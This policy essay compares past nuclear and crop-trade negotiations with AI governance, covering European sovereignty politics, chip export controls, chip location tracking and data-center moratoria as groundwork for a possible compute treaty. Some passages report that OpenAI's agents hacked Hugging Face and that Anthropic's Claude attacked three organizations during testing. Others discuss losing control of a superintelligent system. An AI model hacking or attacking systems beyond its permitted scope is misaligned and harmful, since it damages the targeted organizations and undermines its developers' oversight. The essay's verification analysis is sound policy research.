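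The US government had also begun to withhold help from Britain before Congress required it to. Arneson, a State Department official, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that by the spring of 1946 the British were complaining that they weren't getting the information they needed. The Americans replied that Britain was too exposed to attack to be a safe place for reactors, and that a new agreement could compromise the UN talks. Truman told Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" had covered only basic science. The US thus refused to help an ally partly to protect the UN talks with a rival, and those talks failed.

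The Act made this refusal much harder to reverse. In October 1946 two economic ministers argued that Britain could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them, saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Attlee excluded both ministers from the January 1947 meeting that formally approved work on the bomb.

Bevin's remark makes the decision sound more nationalistic than it probably was. The remark comes from an official's recollection on television 36 years later, and the minutes of the January meeting record Bevin's views in more measured terms. *What's the Context?* (2022), by a British government historian, describes ministers who felt vulnerable when NATO was still two years away and they could not count on American protection. A commentator in a British Academy discussion of the records found hardly any trace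 in them of the idea that a great historic nation should never put its ultimate trust in anyone else. Britain wanted a bomb it could control, but it also kept asking for American help.

The United States became more willing to share information with Britain when it needed uranium. Under an interim arrangement in 1946, the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and Britain was soon storing much more than it could use while the American program ran short. In January 1948 they agreed to exchange information in nine areas, and the US got most of the ore. The Netherlands and Taiwan could similarly use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain.

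Full cooperation took another decade. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and later that month Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would try to change the law. Britain tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in November. Congress removed the restrictions in June 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement on July 3, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958).

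Nationalism in Congress therefore seems to have prolonged a breach between allies that security fears and the UN talks had started. Rivalry with the Soviet Union contributed to the original secrecy. It later helped end that secrecy, because Sputnik made Britain more useful to the US. The two countries then cooperated on improving their weapons. If shared fear of China brought the US and its allies together on AI, they might likewise cooperate on building it faster.

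### The right to refuse modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and the first cargoes reached Europe that autumn. Europeans were already worried about food safety because the British government had admitted in March that mad cow disease had probably killed people. Many thought Monsanto and other American seed companies were forcing an unwanted product on them. In June 1999 five European governments, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules.

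African governments were also concerned that patented crops could make their farmers dependent on foreign companies, since many save seed from one harvest to plant the next. The Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher became the leading negotiator for African and other developing countries, which wanted the right to decide what entered their territory.

These critics' opposition to foreign companies increased the demand for international law, because they needed an agreement that would help countries refuse imports. Under world trade rules, a country that refuses an import on health or environmental grounds must generally give a scientific justification, and a poor country might struggle to defend its decision against the US alone. A treaty could establish a right of refusal and require exporters to supply the evidence.

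Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 conservation treaty, began negotiating rules in the mid-1990s. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999 because six large crop exporters, including the US, Canada and Argentina, feared that the rules would obstruct the grain trade. The negotiators reached a compromise in Montreal in January 2000.

The 2000 Cartagena Protocol uses a procedure called advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and describe the organism and its risks. The importing country has 90 days from receiving the notice to acknowledge it and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. The exporter cannot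 treat a failure to answer as consent.

The importing country must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, but it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for it. It can also refuse the import when the science is uncertain, and consider some social and economic effects if its other treaty obligations allow.

The exporters' main gain was a lighter procedure for grain intended for food, animal feed or processing. This procedure covers most of the trade by volume. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must post the information on a shared database within 15 days, and importing countries can then apply their own laws. The protocol also exempts many human medicines and has easier rules for organisms in transit or in sealed laboratories.

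The protocol took effect in September 2003. Its members include the European Union, China, India and Brazil, but several of the largest exporters, including Canada, Australia and Argentina, have stayed out. Only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity can join the protocol, and the US is not one. George H. W. Bush refused to sign the convention in 1992. Bill Clinton signed it the following year, but the Senate never voted on it. American opponents worried about patents and foreign influence over land use. Successive governments also had little reason to press for a protocol that made it easier for other countries to refuse American exports.

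### The trade dispute

The US, Canada and Argentina went to the World Trade Organization in May 2003 to challenge Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. A panel decided in 2006 that the European Union had in effect stopped approving them between June 1999 and August 2003, causing undue delay. It also found that six member states had banned particular crops without adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it did not object to Europe requiring approval before sale.

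The Cartagena Protocol gave Europe little help in this dispute. The panel did not think it had to take the protocol into account, because none of the three complaining countries was a party to it. A country can therefore claim a right under one treaty and still lose under another. An AI agreement that let countries refuse foreign systems could leave them open to the same kind of loss under trade rules.

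But the ruling did not force Europeans to plant modified crops. The US asked for permission to retaliate but did not go through with it. In 2015 the European Union let its members ban cultivation without proving that a crop was dangerous, and more than half of them banned it in at least part of their territory. European farmers kept feeding imported modified soybeans to their animals, so governments were selective about what they refused.

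Refusing could also do harm. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia rejected American maize aid because it might be genetically modified. Several of its neighbors accepted the aid on condition that the maize was milled first, so that people could eat it but not plant it. Milling addressed most of the environmental concern with much less harm to people than refusing the aid, though it did not address the concern that the food itself was unsafe.

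### Nationalist populists with nuclear weapons

Researchers have also studied whether nationalist populists make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous. Oliver Meier and Maren Vieluf studied Donald Trump, Boris Johnson, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin, and argued that such leaders talk loosely about nuclear weapons, make unpredictable decisions against expert advice, and neglect allies and institutions for short-term gain. *Is nationalist populism creating new nuclear dangers?* (Alvira, 2022) summarizes their argument and four replies.

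Rajeswari Rajagopalan doubted that populists' rhetoric had much practical effect. Modi's remarks about India's arsenal did not lead to a formal change in the country's nuclear doctrine, and she thought aggressive authoritarian states were a greater danger. Michael Cohen asked how researchers could distinguish the effects of populism from ordinary mistakes in judgment, and whether Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong were also nationalist populists. Four leaders are too few to answer his questions, especially without a comparison group of other leaders in similar crises.

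Jacques Hymans objected that Meier and Vieluf were too generous to the conventional governments of the Cold War. The McMahon Act supports this objection, because with it the United States broke its word to an ally under a president whom few would call a populist. But Hymans also thought that Meier and Vieluf underestimated the dangers of populists. A populist might care less about an attack on regions that vote for the opposition, or might demand concessions from domestic opponents before responding to one. A populist might treat an AI-driven cyberattack on one region's hospitals or power grid the same way.

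Nina Tannenwald agreed that loose talk was dangerous but noted that leaders can also use words to reduce tension. Trump threatened North Korea and then, when it suited him, announced that the country was no longer a nuclear threat.

### Can countries protect themselves from AI at the border?

The table compares the two negotiations on the points that matter most for AI.

| | Nuclear control, 1946 | Modified crops, 2000 |
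|---|---|---|
| Where the danger came from | Plants inside a rival country | Seeds and grain entering the country |
| What had to be checked | Mines, laboratories and factories abroad | Cargoes and documents at the border |
| Whose participation was essential | The US and the Soviet Union | The importing countries |
| What sovereignty meant in practice | Keeping foreign inspectors out | Keeping unwanted imports out |
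| Result | No agreement | A treaty without the US |

AI resembles genetically modified crops when the harm comes from a product that people in the country use. A government can require tests before a company sells an AI system there, and block the system if the company refuses. Many complaints by nationalists outside the US concern such products, including chatbots that don't support the local language or mishandle citizens' data. A consent treaty could let small countries share test results and put the burden of proof on developers. It would probably need a faster timetable than the Cartagena Protocol, because a company can release a new model before a 270-day review of the last one ends.

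Importers can also influence what companies develop. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat after North American farmers worried that buyers in Japan and Europe would reject it. A large group of countries that refused untested AI might persuade companies to test more. But farmers would have lost export sales by growing the wheat, while an AI company could keep using a powerful system for its own research even if no foreign country allowed it.

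Frontier risks are much closer to the nuclear case. A country that bans every American chatbot can still suffer a cyberattack by an American or Chinese AI system, or an epidemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with the help of one. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though nobody had imported them. Protection against such accidents has to begin where companies build and test the systems, so outsiders need some way to see what happens there.

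In several ways, AI looks even harder to control than nuclear weapons did. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead its development, that it is already valuable throughout the economy, and that verification appears more difficult. More nuclear weapons add less security once a country is sure it can retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions.

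The balance of power favors an agreement more now than it did in 1946. Only the United States had the bomb then, so it and the Soviet Union had no comparable weapons to give up. American and Chinese AI are close enough that both countries would have advanced systems to limit, and neither could count on a long monopoly. If nationalists succeeded in widening the American lead, conditions would become more like those of 1946.

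Governments could also start with something less ambitious than the Baruch Plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. For AI, this could mean that international inspectors visit only the largest data centers and national regulators oversee the rest. Nationalists would have less to object to, but inspectors would still have to enter the facilities that the American and Chinese governments most want to protect.

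## Does resistance to American AI companies abroad lead to joint rules or to more national programs?

On June 13, 2026, American officials gave Anthropic an hour and a half to limit who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its strongest models, according to *Programmable Sovereignty*. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The Cartagena Protocol helps a country keep out foreign seeds, but a similar right to refuse foreign AI would not help a country that fears losing AI it already relies on.

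Critics outside the US therefore often have a different complaint from Sanders or Bannon, which is that the AI companies answer to a foreign government. Ministers and centrist parties say this as readily as populists do. These critics want digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, computing and AI on which it depends. After the cutoff, a member of France's Assemblée nationale said that AI was no longer a market but a weapon, and that Washington was pursuing "a strategy of domination." Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thought instead that the administration had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had not seriously considered its allies.

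Other countries do depend on American companies, which control about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Three of these companies held about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to another question in the Assemblée nationale. Governments can respond by joining others to set terms for the companies, and those terms could become part of an agreement on frontier risks. They can also pay for their own models and data centers, as the European Union is doing while it pursues joint terms, but an agreement would then have more developers and sites to cover.

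### Europe's nationalists want sovereignty and lighter rules

In January 2026 the European Parliament voted by 471 to 68 for a resolution on reducing Europe's reliance on foreign technology. Sarah Knafo, a French far-right member, had written the original report, which made six recommendations for protecting infrastructure and depending less on outside providers (Euronews, 2025). Four mainstream groups then replaced nearly all of it with their own text, and Knafo still voted for the result (Agence Europe, *European Parliament adopts Sarah Knafo’s report on EU sovereignty after political tug-of-war*). The mainstream groups did not dispute that Europe was too dependent, but they wanted to keep the far right from getting credit.

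The two sides disagree more about regulation. In June 2026 the Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, a package that postponed some obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and banned tools that create fake nude images. The votes come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the reasons in the last column come from Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

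| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 20 | 6 | 51 | Did not simplify the rules enough |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 | Did not simplify the rules enough |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 | Did not simplify the rules enough |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 | The EU had "yielded to blackmail" |
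| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | The EU had "yielded to blackmail" |
| Whole Parliament | 423 | 57 | 174 | |

The three nationalist and conservative groups abstained because they wanted weaker rules, and the Left voted no because it wanted to keep the stronger ones. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), the group that includes Giorgia Meloni's party, said in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* that European companies were struggling under regulatory pressure. This fits De Cleen's finding that Europe's radical right usually spares the nation's own businesses. Hawley and Bannon want the state to restrain their own country's AI companies, while many European nationalists want the state to help European AI companies, few of which exist yet.

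In French party texts, anger at American companies can turn into anger at the EU. Debout la France (2025), a small nationalist party, accused the European Commission of selling and trading French people's data while entrusting their digital needs to big American companies. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy for Marine Le Pen's National Rally, favors using government purchasing to build up French companies, according to Souveraine Tech's *La commande publique est un véritable levier pour le développement des entreprises*. But Édouard Jordan, another National Rally deputy, asked the French government whether an EU law on digital markets was limiting Europeans' access to AI tools. Most of those tools are American, so his question favored American companies.

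None of this shows how these parties would vote on superintelligence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Omnibus mainly delayed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI and left the EU's powers over the most capable models intact. A party can want less paperwork for small software firms and still want limits on OpenAI. But the nationalists also argue that Europe must stay competitive in the "global AI race," in the words of ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, and that argument would count against a limit that also applied to European companies.

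### What the EU can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand to evaluate a general-purpose AI model before its release in Europe, restrict its sale there, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

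These powers may soon get their first serious test. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations during testing. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) cites in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

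The AI Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened while the companies were testing their models. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law covers such research. If they are right, the EU can control what American companies sell in Europe but has little say over what they build at home, where the most dangerous accidents would probably start.

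European rules can still influence development indirectly. A company that must test a model to sell it in Europe may find it cheaper to test every model than to build a separate European version. This is known as the Brussels effect, and it works only for models that the company wants to sell. The EU also needs people to do the checking. Lawfare cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget of the EU's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

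### How Washington has responded

Trump has treated foreign digital rules as a trade issue. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. A former drafter of digital regulations told a French National Assembly inquiry that old colleagues in the US State Department spoke of an order to block European digital rules. This account is secondhand but consistent with Trump's public statements.

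The threats' effect in Europe is harder to judge. The Conservative's *EU Has Postponed the AI Act*, which favors digital sovereignty and opposes the Act, cites Politico's reporting that the Trump administration pressed for the delay. But the technology industry and several European governments, including France and Germany, also pressed for it, and pressure from any of them might have been enough to cause the delay. The Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic afterward, so the threats have not stopped it from using its powers over the most capable models.

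The US has also tried to keep its partners from organizing separately. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, but could not determine whether the department had sent it or would. Under the draft, joining Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, would be incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But Brookings points out that the wording never mentions China and could equally cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea.

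China's drive to reduce its dependence on the US is a state program, not populist opposition to AI companies. The government has extended export controls on rare earths and blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese origins. For other countries, China matters mainly as an alternative to American suppliers. Its openly downloadable models are close to the best American ones and cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for those countries to build their own.

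### Leicht's case for national ambition

Many people who worry about frontier risks have hoped that middle powers, states with influence but no leading AI developer, could push the US and China toward safer development. In January 2026, Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this strategy fails and does harm. The EU could once write technical rules that mid-level officials negotiated and companies quietly adopted. Now that AI is a major political issue, any company that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the White House for help. Leicht thought the UN had even less influence, and he doubted that most powerful AI decision-makers had heard of a recent call there for "red lines" on AI use.

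Leicht thinks the harm occurs on both sides of the Atlantic. American safety advocates have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation. Advocates in Europe and Canada ask their governments to use scarce influence to protect the world when voters expect those governments to protect their own country. Some have been reluctant to support European data centers because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race, and he thinks this makes them look disloyal.

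Leicht wants advocates to help their governments with AI strategy instead. Criminals with AI may attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare, so advocates could promote defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They could also help governments prepare for job losses. If American AI replaces German workers, the US can tax the resulting profits, but Germany mostly cannot. Leicht accepts that this work might reduce governments' interest in safety regulation for a while, but thinks a stronger middle power might later have some influence over how the US and China develop AI.

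Events since January support parts of this argument. The June cutoff showed how little weight Washington gave its allies, and Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme to control" AI suggests that foreign pressure can become a target. But Leicht also predicted that the EU would struggle to enforce any rule that became a real burden, and the planned investigations will test that. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least replied to the Commission's questions. Foreign governments may therefore be able to get information from American companies even if they can't slow them down, and an agreement on accidents or testing would need that kind of information.

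The argument has a larger weakness for anyone who wants to halt superintelligence. Defenses help against criminals and perhaps against epidemics, but they would do little for Canada if an American company lost control of a system able to overpower governments. Canada would need the company to stop, which Leicht considers out of reach.

### Access or restraint

Other proposals start from the same resentment of American power but reach different conclusions. Franklin (2026) thinks the rift between the US and its allies could make cooperation on safety easier. China had little reason to trust Britain on AI while Britain was closely aligned with the US, but it might listen now. Middle powers could require safety reports from every company in their markets and set up joint procedures for accidents. If China accepted some of these rules, Americans who favor caution could argue that safety need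 not mean losing the race, and a president after Trump might join. This depends on China wanting the rules for their own sake, but it might only want to divide the Western allies.

The most forceful plan comes from ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, in a paper that Leicht discusses. In his account, middle powers would form a coalition to stop dangerous development and threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure if the US refused. He praises the paper for stating candidly what the plan would require but thinks no coalition would stick to it, since the US could offer any member a great deal to leave.

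Two other writers would use joint pressure mainly to get access to American AI. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that allies pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands alone gained almost no leverage from this because the US could respond through trade, finance and security. A group might withstand that better, although the US could again try to break it up one member at a time.

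Forethought, a research organization, suggests that allies should be willing to send chips and chip-making equipment to China if the US denies them advanced AI. It adds that they might demand kill switches on American data centers so that the US could not later withdraw access. If the US seemed headed for total dominance, Forethought says, allies should demand a pause and then insist that any superintelligence be built to refuse to crush them.

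Bargaining for access could work against restraint. A government with guaranteed access to the best American models benefits when they improve and would lose out if a treaty froze them. The same Dutch and Korean chip products could also support a demand for a pause, but a country can't easily promise to keep supplying them in return for access while threatening to withhold them unless development slows. Sovereignty movements would probably choose access, because their voters noticed when Fable 5 disappeared and have not yet experienced a loss of control over AI.

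The UN includes countries that have no such products to bargain with. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence without prescribing policy, the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and neither covers military AI. Leicht rightly objects that the UN cannot compel an unwilling great power, but the panel can publish without American consent. Its reports could give governments a common account of the dangers, which would be useful if an accident later made the US or China more willing to negotiate.

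Countries may also move toward joint rules without negotiating them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, finds that separate national rules increasingly address the same dangers. South Korea's law and China's technical standards both set a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ training operations, and a bipartisan draft in the US Congress would set a comparable one. Several governments also want tests before release and quick reports of serious accidents. Nationalists can accept this more easily than a treaty because each parliament writes its own law. But models above the threshold face closer scrutiny, not a ban, and the threshold is 100 times higher than the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Similar national laws would therefore make it easier to write an agreement on testing, but would help much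 less in reaching agreement on a halt.

### More developers and more sites

Governments are putting more money into national programs than into joint rules, though the sums are small beside American spending. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large AI data centers called "gigafactories." In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, offering up to €10 billion in public money and hoping for at least €20 billion from private investors. India has a $1.1 billion program, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, but important Indian government services still run on Amazon's cloud. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, which is more each day than India's entire program.

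These programs hardly affect the race at the frontier, because the leader has to worry about the competitor just behind it, not one that is years behind. But they would matter a great deal to a halt. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, the cluster would need only about ten hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would forbid. Noetra has shown no interest in building superintelligence, but a treaty would have to cover its cluster, so Japan would have to consent. Every gigafactory would add another site that a treaty would have to cover.

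The additional sites would be easy to find, because governments announce these projects and most use American chips. Inspecting them would be harder politically, because a government that built a data center to escape foreign control would be especially reluctant to admit American and Chinese inspectors.

A serious attempt to reach the frontier would change the AI race. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centers to house them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to keep voters and local industries from turning against it. He thought the EU, Canada and Australia were the most likely members. The US could cut off their chips, so they would have to threaten to withhold European machines and materials in return. Leicht expected governments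 to balk at the price, but in a later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he still called the project the only true hedge against the US restricting access.

Resentment of the US gives governments a reason to fund a joint AI project, but nationalism also makes one less likely, because governments compete over which country will host the data centers, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. Brookings calls this "nationalist fragmentation" and considers it Europe's deeper problem. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their efforts and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where they are stronger. That would probably add less to frontier risks than a European rival to OpenAI. The EU's envoy for industrial AI seems to want faster action. He said in November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the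 US and China, and he asked for simpler rules and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

Leicht thought a fully funded project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the US and China alone to last roughly that long, so a European-led project could end it. The project might also change what its members want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, only the countries that do not lead in AI preferred international rules. Germans may favor joint limits partly because Germany has no frontier company to lose. A government that had spent its share of $500 billion on one would find a halt much harder to accept.

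## Can chip controls favored by nationalists become the basis of a compute agreement?

Most of the AI data centers planned outside China will depend on American chips, so the US government can attach conditions to their export. American nationalists want strict conditions, to keep the chips away from China. Some of the measures they support would also produce information that a compute agreement needs, such as where the chips are and who is renting them. But these measures give China another reason to make its own chips, which no foreign authority tracks.

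### Why an agreement would start with chips

Chips are the usual basis for an AI agreement because inspectors can count them, few companies make them, and large data centers are hard to hide. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, since anyone with access can copy them.

Scher and colleagues describe a treaty body that would find existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what all of them are doing. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, spying, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Checking use is the hardest job. Inspectors would first have to work out whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and they would need continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could check this on the chip itself. American chip controls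 could help a lot with finding and tracking chips but hardly at all with checking their use.

### Locating exported chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, comes closest to what a treaty body would want. Its purpose is to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), officials could locate chips through inspections, statements by the companies that own them, or signals from the chips.

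The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, closer than any Chinese data center. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network delays could explain it. The chip must also contain a secret key, because otherwise a smuggler could have another machine answer.

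The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet it. Nvidia's later announcement partly supports his account. On November 30 the company said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks chips' locations partly by timing messages (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It already monitors more than 100,000 chips, though four clusters of the size Japan's Noetra project plans would need more than it monitors now.

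The bill has weaknesses even as a measure against smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and on-site inspection is only one of several kinds that would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice, so that nobody can move the chips out before the auditors arrive. The bill's wording would allow random visits but not guarantee them.

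A more basic problem for a treaty body is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries. China would worry most about data centers in places like Texas and Virginia, which the bill wouldn't cover. Nvidia could probably use the same technology in the United States with little difficulty, but American nationalists who want to track chips in countries like Malaysia may be outraged if Chinese officials can track American data centers.

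China would also have to trust the results, and it is unlikely to rely on reports from an American company's software. Each country could instead run its own servers and time the chips' replies itself, because the speed of light limits both in the same way. The two sides would still need to agree on how to protect the keys inside the chips. A location signal also would not show whether a chip was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

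### Renting chips overseas

Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls on chip exports by renting computing on American chips from data centers in third countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

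Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large project. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

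The US rule gives foreign data centers a reason, which they mostly lacked before, to find out who their customers' parent companies are and how much computing each customer uses. A treaty body would need the same records to stop a developer from spreading a forbidden project across several countries. But it would need them for every large customer, and the rule applies only to customers from certain countries.

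The American threshold is also too high for a strict treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the American threshold for a little over two weeks and train a model that the treaty would ban. The threshold may be low enough for the milder aim of tracking the very largest projects.

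The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can be exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A sales executive for an American company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that additional safeguards were good but he worried about "vilifying an entire region." A compute agreement would need these countries' consent to inspect their data centers, and they might be less willing to give it after the US has treated them as suspects.

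In the same rule, the administration formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's government issued in January 2025. That rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controls on some model weights. It would have been a better basis for a chip register than anything now in force, because it covered the whole world. But it angered American companies and allies, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The surviving controls target China, other adversaries and countries that might supply them. These controls are easier to defend to American nationalists but give a less complete picture of the world's chips.

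### The chip bills in the defense package

In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to its annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills' supporters needed, although Congress had yet to vote on the final package.

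Republican Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. A treaty body would learn very little from a ban like this, because chips that never reach China create no records there. Its main effect on an agreement would be to change who could offer China chips in a negotiation.

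The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. An earlier version would have banned the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed this so that the companies would need American permission.

That change could matter to a treaty body, because counting Chinese chips has to start at the factories, and the foreign engineers who service the equipment there are among the few outsiders who see it. Applications to service the machines would give American officials a partial list of what was running and where. If officials refused every application, they would slow the factories but lose that source of information.

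### Sanders's moratorium

Unlike the other measures, Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centers would control American computing, but it is much less likely to become law. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

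A ban on new data centers is one of the easiest limits to verify, since satellites can photograph construction sites. If both countries adopted one, each could monitor the other without sending inspectors. A ban on upgrades is much harder to check from outside, because a company can replace old chips with faster ones without changing the building's appearance.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill would also require the energy secretary to publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, and let the department issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The reports would cover water, noise, wages, financing and electricity, because Sanders wrote the bill with neighbors and workers in mind. They would not have to include the number of chips or what the chips were doing, but electricity use gives a rough idea of the number. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and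 the cooling, so a 20-megawatt data center could run about 14,000 of them. Chinese officials could make the same calculation from the public reports, without any treaty.

The bill's ban on exports to countries without comparable laws covers hardware for AI data centers and for training or running AI on a large scale. The ban never mentions China but would currently apply to it, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news article on Sanders' Senate office website.

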